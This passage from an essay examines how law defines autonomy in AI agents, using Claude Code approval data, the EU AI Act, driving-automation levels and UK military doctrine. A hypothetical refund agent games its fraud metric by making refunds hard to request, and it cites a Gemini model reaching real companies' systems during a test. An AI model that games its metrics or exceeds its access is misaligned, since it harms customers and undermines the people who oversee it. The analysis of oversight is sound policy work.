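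| The whole session | "Reduce fraudulent refunds" | Everything the agent does afterwards |

In each row, a human has approved something that led to the closures. Even the most thorough arrangement, approval of every tool call, does not cover every decision the agent makes. The agent needed no permission to spare the kettle buyers by leaving them out of its next plan. If it had failed to notice that another group of customers had all bought the same faulty toaster, the clerk would have had no request to refuse.

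It is also unclear whether a standing rule counts as involvement in a later decision. A manager who in March allowed the agent to close marked accounts contributed to a closure in June, much as someone who sets a thermostat contributes to the boiler switching on. The British phrase "in the taking of the decision" seems to require more than that. It is harder to say whether a clerk who approved a plan five minutes before the closures was involved in the decision.

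### 600 requests in an eight-hour shift

The law may not apply to the closure of an ordinary shop account. Clearwater lists finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare as examples of the significant decisions that California's law covers. To keep the example within the rules, suppose that the retailer's accounts include store credit, which customers lose when their accounts close.

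Suppose too that the retailer has the scaffold ask a clerk for approval before every tool call. If the agent sends 600 requests while handling refund cases during an eight-hour shift, the clerk has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks.

This average is less alarming than it looks, because the clerk can spend more time on some requests than on others. If 31 of them are closures and the clerk spends ten seconds on each of the other 569, those take about 95 minutes, leaving more than twelve minutes per closure. That should be enough to read an order history properly.

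But the ten-second requests include the first search, which determines whose accounts are at risk even though it looks like a harmless look-up. It finds accounts with more than five refunds in ninety days, so it lists a customer who returned six of sixty orders and omits a customer who returned all five of their orders. If the agent had searched by the share of orders refunded, the first customer would probably have been left alone.

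When the closure request arrives, the clerk sees six refunds and perhaps a note that the customer reported two parcels missing. That could look bad enough for the clerk to approve the request. The screen doesn't show that the case came up because the agent counted refunds instead of comparing them with orders.

To reduce the 600 requests, an engineer would probably remove the approval step for searches, since reading a record changes nothing, and keep it for closures. The clerk would have much more time for each remaining request, but this would make the problem worse because nobody would be asked to approve the search.

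### How people supervise agents in practice

The best recent data on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until this summer asked users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

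Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though some of those rejections must have been requests for a different approach rather than safety objections. Still, plans are easier to assess than isolated commands, and there are far fewer of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

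This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It also seemed to get worse with repetition. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At 48 seconds per request, the retailer's clerk would reach fifty prompts forty minutes into the shift.

The clerk may well do better than the testers did. They weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its product. Part of the decline over a session may also arise because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so account for more of the later responses. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

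Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier that automatically reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and the human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. For this task, human review was much weaker than the classifier and added very little to it. Yet a legal test that accepts any human click would treat the testers' approvals as human involvement and the classifier's as automated processing.

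That comparison has limits for decisions about people. Closing someone's account over six refunds is partly a question of fairness, while whether a command would delete a database is a technical question with a fairly clear answer. If the retailer's policy is unfair, a classifier that follows it could reliably produce unfair decisions.

Many users had stopped approving individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to approve some kinds of command in advance. Nearly all of them had a very broad rule. Of all command-line users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed something almost as broad in practice, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

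In August Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users see an approval request only when the agent initiates one or the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy shows the same move away from step-by-step approval. The longest stretches of unattended work nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the company's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

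Across the systems that customers build on Claude, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude made the estimates and sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. If complex tasks also carry greater risks, a regulator would want the opposite pattern, but this one is hard to avoid when every additional step needs another approval.

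The agent often decides when a human takes part. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of those stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval. If the retailer's agent works this way, it brings in the clerk when it is unsure about a customer, but no one reviews the mistakes it makes confidently. Whether a decision is "solely automated" then depends partly on the agent's own judgment.

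Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require humans to approve every action an agent takes, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit from such a rule, but its evidence on approvals does support the case against requiring them for every action.

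The second half transfers less well to decisions about people. The study acknowledges that programmers can test an agent's code and undo a bad change before it does harm. A clerk who watches closures as they happen can stop the next one, but the last customer has already lost their credit. The clerk is like the operator of an operator-supervised weapon, which US policy still classifies as autonomous.

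### Reviewers with competence, time and authority

Defenders of the human-involvement test can reply that newer rules already exclude inattentive review. California requires the reviewer to do actual analysis and have the power to change the outcome. British law requires meaningful involvement, and LOTI's advice adds that review should be timely and competent. On this view, the 13.6% result shows bad supervision, which the rules would not accept as human involvement.

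A clerk who spends ten seconds on a closure has hardly analysed it, so the decision would remain automated under California's newer test. A clerk who spends twelve minutes, understands what the agent's markings mean and can refuse the closure would probably provide the human involvement the test requires. California's test therefore gives different answers for the two clerks, while a literal reading of "solely" gives the same answer for both.

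Human review is a weaker check on the agent's first search. The competent clerk reviews 31 accounts thoroughly but doesn't see the customers the agent never examined or the other searches it could have run. The clerk may also be reading a summary that the agent wrote. The retailer could help by showing the original query and order records beside each request, but the clerk would then need to judge the search method as well as the customer, which is a different job and perhaps one for a data analyst.

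Suppose the retailer does hire an analyst, who spends a morning on the query and changes it to use the share of orders refunded. That would protect more customers than reviewing individual closures, however carefully. But the analyst hasn't looked at any particular customer's case, so this work probably doesn't count as human involvement in the decision about that customer. The most useful review might therefore have no effect on whether the law classifies the decision as automated.

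A regulator would also find it hard to prove which kind of clerk a company employs. A diligent clerk reviewing an accurate agent leaves much the same approval records as one who clicks without reading. Time spent on each request is weak evidence, because a screen can stay open while the clerk does something else. Anthropic's experiment suggests a better method, in which the retailer could mix in a few accounts that clearly shouldn't be closed and count how many the clerk catches. None of the three laws expressly requires this.

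Serious review also takes time. At twelve minutes each, 31 closures take more than six hours of a clerk's day, which uses up much of what the retailer hoped to save. The retailer might do better to accept that its closures are automated. British law now permits many such decisions, and any customer who objects can have a human look at the case. If ten of the 31 customers object, the clerk reads only ten files, and those customers can supply facts that the agent didn't have, such as a series of parcel thefts from a shared hallway.

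Customers can object to an automated decision only if they know about it. The specific British duty to tell them applies only if there was no meaningful human involvement. A retailer that wants fewer objections therefore has a reason to have a clerk approve decisions and to describe those approvals as meaningful.

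## Degrees and levels of autonomy

Most rules on weapons and automated decisions treat a machine as either autonomous or not, and adding a single human click can change its classification. Other definitions treat autonomy as a matter of degree. This should suit language agents, whose independence varies widely, but it works only if someone can tell how much autonomy an agent has and the law attaches consequences to the amount. The EU's AI Act mentions levels of autonomy but doesn't list any. The car industry has six numbered levels, and some researchers want a similar scale for agents.

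### The threshold in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The definition also refers to objectives and to adapting after deployment.

The EU AI Act refers to "varying levels" of autonomy but contains no scale for measuring them. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, says that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can to some extent operate without human intervention. Any degree of independence above zero therefore seems to be enough to count as autonomy.

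The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support this reading, though they don't bind the courts. They exclude only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A system is independent enough if a person types in the input and it produces an output that nobody exactly specified. A chatbot that suggests a birthday message and an agent that moves money between bank accounts overnight therefore both meet the autonomy criterion.

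So the criterion doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an agent, and it does little to exclude ordinary software. The requirement to infer is the main thing that excludes such software. The European Commission lists standard spreadsheets as outside the definition because they follow fixed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling. Another of its examples is database software that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The retailer's search for accounts with more than five refunds is the same kind of query. An employee could type it without involving an AI system, but if a language agent writes it, the query is part of what an AI system does.

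The phrase "varying levels" comes from the OECD's 2019 AI principles. In 2023, OECD members revised their definition to say that different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy. They worried that people might read the old wording as describing one system whose autonomy changes over time, which "was not the intended reading". The EU kept the older phrase. The reading the OECD wanted to rule out is more useful for language agents, because a single agent can gain or lose independence within an hour.

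### Whether agents need their own category

The European Commission currently considers the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (a model with many possible uses, like the one behind ChatGPT) sufficient to cover agents, according to its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary". In November 2026 the Commission's AI Office offered agents as one of two discussion topics to the Act's Advisory Forum, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

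Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). For most language agents this worry seems misplaced, because they infer, their tool calls affect virtual environments, and they easily pass such a low autonomy threshold. The harder problem is how the law treats them once the definition covers them.

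Defenders of the Act reply that the definition was meant only to establish which systems the Act covers, and that the risk categories determine which obligations apply. The law firm Steptoe explains that an agent's obligations depend on its use and context, not on its technical architecture alone, and CMS, another law firm, ties them to the agent's risk category. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a listed use in an area such as employment or education. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

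This reply works for the definition itself. Like the word "machine", a low threshold is not a flaw if drafters don't rely on it to separate cases. Sorting systems by use also closes a loophole in the rules on automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. An employer therefore couldn't take an agent that rejects job applicants out of the category by having a manager click "approve".

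However, categories based on use can't distinguish between systems that have the same use but different degrees of independence. One shop might have a chatbot that explains its refund policy, and another an agent that decides on refunds and pays them. Neither is obviously on the high-risk list, so the Act would probably treat them much alike. Steptoe points out that data protection, consumer and financial rules may also apply to agents, so the second shop still has legal duties, but they don't come from how autonomous its agent is.

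The categories also fit awkwardly when an agent causes trouble before it reaches the market. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model still being tested, since the Act is built around products entering the market. The Commission responds that providers of the most advanced models must manage risks such as loss of control from the start of a model's large pre-training run.

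The level of autonomy matters in two parts of the Act. For high-risk systems, human oversight must be proportionate to the system's level of autonomy, among other things. Most of the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027. The level of autonomy or tool use can also determine whether the Commission designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This second use assigns autonomy to the model, although the retailer's scaffold and permissions determine much of what its agent can do alone. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, finds that many legal definitions similarly conflate a model's capability with an agent's architecture. In both parts of the Act, a provider or official has to judge the level of autonomy without an agreed scale.

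### How the driving scale works

Carmakers have an agreed scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, divides driving automation into six levels. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the document in 2014.

The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there. This task excludes strategic choices such as whether, when and where to travel (SAE International, 2016). Each automated feature also has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

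The levels combine these elements with a final one, the fallback. When the system fails or the car leaves the domain, someone or something must either keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who takes over on failure | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver | The driver | None |
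| 1, driver assistance | The driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver watches the road | The driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A user, when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5, full automation | The system | The system | Wherever a person could drive |

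According to SAE International, a vehicle's level of driving automation describes how roles are divided between the system and the user, and the manufacturer determines it. A level 4 shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace ranks above a level 3 feature that drives on a busy motorway, because the shuttle never needs a person to take over. A level 2 car remains level 2 even if its driver misuses it by falling asleep.

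Even for driving, a single well-understood task, the boundaries between levels needed clarifying. SAE International (2021) said the main changes in that year's revision included clearer language on the difference between levels 3 and 4.

### Britain's self-driving test

An engineering scale has no legal force of its own. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases a legal threshold on the idea behind the six levels, the division of roles between a person and a system, without adopting the levels themselves.

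Under the British Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. That puts the threshold for autonomy roughly between levels 2 and 3. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature designed for autonomous travel and can travel that way safely and legally in the places and circumstances the feature is meant for. The government can then authorise the vehicle, and a named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle behaves when driving itself.

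Some authorised features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control. While the feature is on, that person generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, although they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so before the immunity ends. Other features need no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The two arrangements correspond loosely to levels 3 and 4.

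Unlike "varying levels" in the EU definition, the British threshold separates a driver who must watch the road from a user who needn't, and it shifts responsibility at that point. This works because someone tests the vehicle beforehand and both parties know when the feature is on.

### Scales for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes an autonomy scale for AI agents to help lawyers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. The paper draws on the rules for autonomous vehicles and uses the British Act to illustrate how such a scale could work. It describes its analysis as preliminary. The scale could appeal to the retailer's clerk, who would like to know when a wrongly closed account is the company's fault rather than the clerk's.

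Feng, McDonald and Zhang give a more detailed scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each of their five levels after the user's role. The right-hand column applies these roles to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | What the clerk would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the search and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
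| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on plans and answers questions while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The roles describe the clerk's work much better than "some degree of independence" does. But they have a gap that matters for law, because an agent's user can be another agent. When the orchestrator approves a subagent's work, the subagent is at level 4, but its approver isn't a person.

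The essay's main practical proposal is the autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the maximum level at which an agent can operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata. For example, a bank's agent might use it to decide how to deal with a retailer's agent.

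In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a required success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise the testers let a user approve or reject its actions, then let the user give advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needs to do so.

This procedure can assign a level that doesn't match the definition. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and two agents handle refunds all night with nobody watching. One gets 95% of cases right alone, so it is at level 5. The other gets 70% right alone but 92% when a clerk rejects its mistakes, so it is at level 4. Yet both are operating with no user involvement, and the level 4 agent is doing more damage.

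The result makes more sense if the certificate is a permission. Level 4 then means that the retailer shouldn't run the weaker agent without an approver, much as a learner's licence requires a qualified driver in the car. But someone has to check that the approver is there. According to the essay, a higher level also needn't mean a higher risk. An agent that can earn money once its user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to one that earns money alone.

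### What a driving level takes for granted

J3016 works because the driving task stays the same. It always includes steering, braking and watching the road, and the levels differ only in how the human and the system share that work. A passenger who tells a driverless taxi to go to the station has already made the strategic decision about where to go. An agent told to "reduce fraudulent refunds" has to make most of the strategic decisions itself. J3016 places such decisions outside the driving task, so none of its levels measure them.

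The domain is harder to carry over to language agents. An agent's tools and permissions can serve as its domain when the tools are narrow. An agent that can only read refund records and issue payments of up to £20 has clear limits, and engineers can test it within them. But an agent with a web browser or a tool that runs code can reach services that its developers never considered, whereas a car designed for motorways meets a fairly predictable set of things on a motorway.

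Falling back is easier for an agent than for a car in one way, because the scaffold can usually pause the agent and wait for a person, while a car at speed has only seconds. But a paused agent isn't always in a safe state. If it stops after closing a customer's account but before transferring their store credit, the customer is worse off than if it had finished or never started.

### One afternoon at the retailer

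Suppose the refund agent starts work at 1 p.m. The scaffold holds each plan until the clerk comments on it, and holds each account closure for approval. The clerk comments on the first plan, telling the agent to search by the share of orders refunded. The clerk is acting as a consultant, so the agent is at level 3.

By 2:00 a backlog has built up, and a supervisor changes one permission. The agent no longer has to wait for comments on its plans, but it still needs approval for closures. This change makes the clerk an approver and puts the agent at level 4.

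At 3:00 an engineer connects a payment tool so that the agent can compensate customers whose parcels went missing. Nobody adds the tool to the list of actions that need approval. The clerk can see payments in the log and switch off the whole agent, but can't refuse an individual payment. The agent is still at level 4 for closures, but it is at level 5 for payments.

At 4:00 the clerk leaves for a dental appointment. Months ago, the engineer set the scaffold to let a request through if nobody answers within ten minutes, so that work wouldn't stall. As a result, the agent now closes accounts unattended as well, and "observer" is a poor description of the clerk, who isn't there to watch.

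The model and the instruction stayed the same all afternoon, but three people moved the agent from level 3 to level 5. Only the supervisor was thinking about how closely anyone should watch it. The payment tool was probably the most serious change, and it raised the level for only one of the two kinds of action.

A defender of levels could object that cars also change levels. The same car may have a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for motorways, and it can switch between them several times on one trip. They could add that a level reflects design, so the clerk's absence shouldn't affect it, just as the driver being asleep doesn't affect the level of a car's feature.

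The objection is partly right. If unanswered requests had stayed pending, the agent would have remained at level 4 for closures while the clerk was out, and the work would have stopped. The agent's level changed because of the ten-minute setting, which is part of the design. But a carmaker designs and tests each feature before drivers use it, and the car shows them which one is on. At the retailer, a supervisor and an engineer redesigned the agent during working hours, and the clerk had no indication that the payment tool worked under different rules.

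The British test handles some of the afternoon better than the five levels do. The test is whether a person is monitoring the agent in order to step in at once, and it gives a clear answer at 4:00, when the clerk leaves. It is less helpful at 3:00, because the clerk sees a payment only once the money has gone, whereas a driver who sees a cyclist can brake before hitting them.

### What a certificate would certify

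Suppose the retailer's agent had a level 3 certificate at 1:00. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ties a certificate to particular technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to a particular environment. Changes to either can invalidate it, and one of the essay's examples is a new tool that can alter a database. The supervisor's change at 2:00 would probably have ended the certificate, and the payment tool at 3:00 almost certainly would have. A bank's agent that read the certificate at 3:30 would have relied on a level that no longer applied.

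The developer could renew the certificate, and the essay allows for a faster procedure when updates are minor. But outsiders can't easily tell which updates are minor. Connecting the payment tool might have taken a few lines of code, but it let the agent spend the retailer's money. If every such change needs an outside evaluation, the retailer will either stop improving its agent or stop reporting the changes.

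A certifier could avoid this by covering every configuration the retailer's staff can create. Since the staff can switch off any approval, the certifier would have to rate the agent at level 5, along with almost any other agent whose owner controls the scaffold. That would repeat the problem with the EU's threshold, which puts a chatbot and an agent that moves money in the same category.

A certificate would stay valid longer if it covered limits that the retailer's staff can't quickly change. The certifier might check that closures and payments always need a person's approval, that every new tool needs approval at first, and that unanswered requests lapse. The agent could then gain tools and change its plans without rising above level 4 for the most important actions. The model's supplier couldn't obtain this certificate alone, because the limits are part of the retailer's scaffold. The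 certificate also wouldn't show whether the clerk reads the requests, and Anthropic's test of approval prompts gives some reason to doubt that the clerk does.

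## Goals and human-set objectives in legal definitions

A level of autonomy shows how closely people supervise an agent, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. Several legal definitions describe a system in terms of its objectives, and some require a human to have set them.

### From "human-defined" to "implicit" objectives

The US Code (2024) defines artificial intelligence, in its chapter on federal AI research, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD's original definition, recorded in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, used the same phrase. The revised OECD definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" without mentioning who set them. The EU's AI Act adopted that wording.

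The thermostat's human-set objective is 19 degrees, so it meets this criterion under any of these wordings, but other conditions exclude it. The full US text, which SLU reproduces, says that AI systems abstract what they perceive into models, and the EU definition requires inference. A defender of these definitions could fairly reply that drafters never meant "objectives" to distinguish one system from another.

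"Human-defined" looks more selective, because software can also write objectives. The retailer's orchestrator wrote the subagent's instruction, "mark accounts that show signs of refund abuse". If a person must have written the objective, the subagent's task doesn't qualify, and an agent could move work outside the definition by delegating it. If a person only needs to have started the chain, every objective qualifies. A court would probably avoid the first result by relying on the word "can", since the subagent could pursue a human's objective even though this one came from software. That reading keeps the subagent inside the definition, but it means "human-defined" excludes almost nothing.

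### The survey of eleven definitions

Recent official descriptions of agents put more emphasis on goals. *Mind the Gap* quotes several, none of them binding. The EU's data protection supervisor describes agentic AI as designed for complex, overarching goals rather than isolated tasks. The government of New South Wales describes an agent as software that "identifies tasks to achieve a goal". A European Commission report even describes agentic AI as able to "set goals" itself, which is hard to reconcile with a definition under which humans are expected to set them.

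The survey compares eleven texts with the technical documentation of six AI companies and identifies four recurring errors:

- Drafters attribute human faculties, such as judgement, to software that predicts text.
- Some define agentic AI as several agents working together, although a single agent with write access to a database can do plenty of damage.
- Many treat autonomy as a matter of degree, when the important change is putting a model in a loop with tools.
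- Some describe agents as learning from experience, when the model usually stays fixed and the scaffold only feeds it old text.

The point about multiple agents is a useful correction, since a rule limited to orchestrators would miss a lone agent that closes customer accounts. The point about learning is right about the model, but it doesn't follow that the system hasn't changed. If the refund agent's stored notes come to include "customers from this postcode usually lie", the agent will treat those customers differently next week.

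*Mind the Gap* proposes defining an agentic AI system as an autonomous system that works towards "defined goals" by perceiving its surroundings, planning and taking a series of actions with the help of tools and other agents. Under this definition, the system does so "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

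This definition repeats some of the errors it was meant to fix. It uses "autonomous" to explain agentic AI without defining the word, "minimal" makes human intervention a matter of degree again, and "perceiving" and "planning" are the kind of human vocabulary that the survey criticises in others. The clause about guardrails would do the most harm in a statute. If it were read literally, an agent that ignored its instructions would no longer count as an agentic AI system, and the rules for such systems would stop applying to it. Drafters could fix this by writing "designed to operate within".

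The evidence is also weaker than "eleven regulatory instruments" suggests. One of the eleven is a bank's press release, another is an academic working paper, and the Singapore framework dates from 2020, before language agents were widely used. The survey's standard of accuracy also comes from companies that sell agents.

### From less fraud to fewer refunds

The refund agent can go wrong even when the developer has set proper access controls. *Mind the Gap*, however, argues that the system prompt, the tool permissions and the surrounding software strictly limit what an agent does, so if an agent uses data in some new way, the developer failed to set proper access controls.

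Suppose an engineer gives the agent a tool for editing the shop's online refund form so it can fix confusing questions. The scaffold also shows the agent a weekly count of fraudulent refunds. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, of which 50 are fraudulent. The agent adds a compulsory photo, a request for the barcode from the original packaging and a five-day wait. Requests fall to 600 a week, of which 20 are fraudulent.

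This is a success by the agent's measure, because fraud has fallen by 60%. The fraudulent share of requests has also dropped, from 5% to about 3.3%. But honest requests have fallen from 950 to 580, so 370 honest customers a week are giving up. The goal of reducing fraudulent refunds has in effect become one of making refunds hard to request.

The agent had permission to edit the form, and an access control can't easily distinguish an edit that clarifies a question from one that discourages customers. The prompt didn't prevent the second kind either. *Mind the Gap* accepts elsewhere that prompts don't bind a model, when it calls a proposal for agents that check treaties before acting "merely advanced prompt engineering".

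The statutory wording supports either answer on whether the new goal is human-defined, because it has no rule for goals that an agent derives from other goals. The retailer could say that nobody asked for the new goal, while a customer could say that it was a means to a goal the retailer set and that nobody ruled it out.

Banning derived goals would effectively ban agents. Nobody at the retailer had stated the goal of searching for accounts with more than five refunds either, but the agent couldn't have done its job without some goal of that kind. A useful rule would distinguish goals that serve an instruction from goals that replace it.

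One possible test is whether the retailer would have approved the goal beforehand. A manager would probably have approved the account search, and might also have approved the new form, since paying 370 fewer legitimate refunds a week saves a lot of money. This test protects a principal from its own agent, but it does little to protect customers when the principal benefits from the agent's mistake.

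Defenders of the existing definitions can reply that other law protects those customers. A shop that obstructs refunds it legally owes is breaking consumer law, whether a manager or an agent designed the form. This reply seems right about liability after the harm, but it helps less with duties that apply beforehand, such as risk assessment, because the retailer would naturally assess the system as a tool for reducing fraud.

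The AI Act has the same difficulty. It relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", although under recital 12 a system's objectives may differ from that purpose. "Make refunds hard to request" could count as an implicit objective under the Act's definition, but the definition does not require anyone to look for one.

An agent's objective can also change in the middle of a task. A manager might type "stop losing regular customers", and the agent might then shorten a form. Anyone auditing the agent's objective would therefore have to specify a time. A thermostat's owner can change its setting too, but an engineer can test the whole range of temperatures in advance, whereas no one can test every instruction that a prompt might contain. The scaffold could record every instruction and its author, including instructions that agents write for each other, but this record wouldn't show how the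 agent interpreted them.

Finally, it is hard to say which part of the system the goal belongs to. The developer trained the model to read instructions in a certain way. The prompt gives it the role of fraud investigator and doesn't mention honest customers. The scaffold reports the number of fraudulent refunds, but not the number of people who abandoned the form. A different model might have left the form unchanged, and so might the same model if it had seen how many people gave up. The goal of obstructing refunds came from the training, prompt and scaffold together, so an inspector who examined only the model might never find it.

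### Britain's test of understanding intent

A stricter definition can require a machine to understand its objective. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2017 doctrine publication from the UK Ministry of Defence, reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system acts to bring about a desired state and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The publication classed a system that follows predefined rules as only "automated".

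The doctrine stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that they did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all". The campaign group Article 36 objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that a promise not to build infeasible machines placed no limit on feasible ones. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the ministry had picked up a non-technical meaning of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program.

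In 2018, a House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and wanted a new one within eight months, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports. The ministry replied that governments had not yet agreed on an international definition, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. If that drone simply attacked whatever matched a stored pattern, the 2017 doctrine would have classed it as automated rather than autonomous.

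### Whether language agents now meet the British test

If "understanding" is read practically, ordinary language agents now meet the doctrine's test. The retailer's instruction didn't mention faulty products, yet the agent worked out that the retailer didn't mean to include people returning the same model of kettle. The military planning agent can turn "Keep the northern supply road open until morning", a fair example of higher-level intent, into particular actions. The doctrine's other category fits badly because nobody wrote a set of rules that leads from the instruction to those actions.

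The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) accepted that even a landmine can count as autonomous in a technical sense. However, it said that in legal and ethical debates the word is arguably reserved for sentient beings. It concluded that no machine is autonomous in this stricter sense, because every machine works only after a human has started it on a task.

That last argument is too broad, because it also applies to a soldier who sets out on a mission after an officer gives an order. Requiring sentience would at least exclude machines consistently, but weapons inspectors would then have to determine whether software is conscious, which they cannot do.

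The practical reading is also flawed. The doctrine requires a system to understand intent and take "appropriate action", so an agent that misunderstands its orders seems less autonomous than one that follows them well. If the planning agent bombed a bridge on the road it was meant to keep open, its developer could argue that it was merely automated. A better definition would cover any system that acts on its own interpretation of an intended effect, even if that interpretation is wrong.

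With that repair, the British test would make a useful distinction that the US directive doesn't. Under the directive, one button that approves forty nominations makes the planning agent semi-autonomous. Under the British doctrine, human oversight "may still be present" in an autonomous system, so the planning agent would be autonomous with or without the button, while a homing missile would remain automated. The test would still miss weapons that kill by matching patterns, so it couldn't replace a test based on human control.

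### Britain's current position

Britain no longer has an official definition. The ministry has withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, and its 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. In late 2023 another Lords committee proposed definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons, and its definition of fully autonomous weapons was close to the American one. The government declined to adopt any definition, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

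The government's main reason was tactical, as it expected campaigners to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it considered a threat to British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also argued that a definition based on a system's potential could cover systems whose controls prevent any autonomous behaviour in practice. The second argument has some force for language agents, since the same model may be able to do almost anything or almost nothing, depending on its scaffold.

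Without a definition, outsiders can't check what the British government has promised. Lord Clement-Jones complained in an April 2024 debate that the lack of one lets Britain assert that it has no fully autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Lord Browne said in the same debate that the government was understood to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", which leaves words such as "desired" and "goals" unclear.

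Little had changed by late 2026. A minister's October 20 answer about regulating military AI listed resolutions and forums but no definition (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain's new defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion by 2030 to "autonomous systems", a term that in the vocabulary of 2017 meant machines that might never exist.

An international definition doesn't look close either. A minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that Britain considers the Geneva weapons convention the right forum. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference there in November 2026 did not agree on a treaty mandate because of American and Russian opposition.

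### Whether an agent has goals at all

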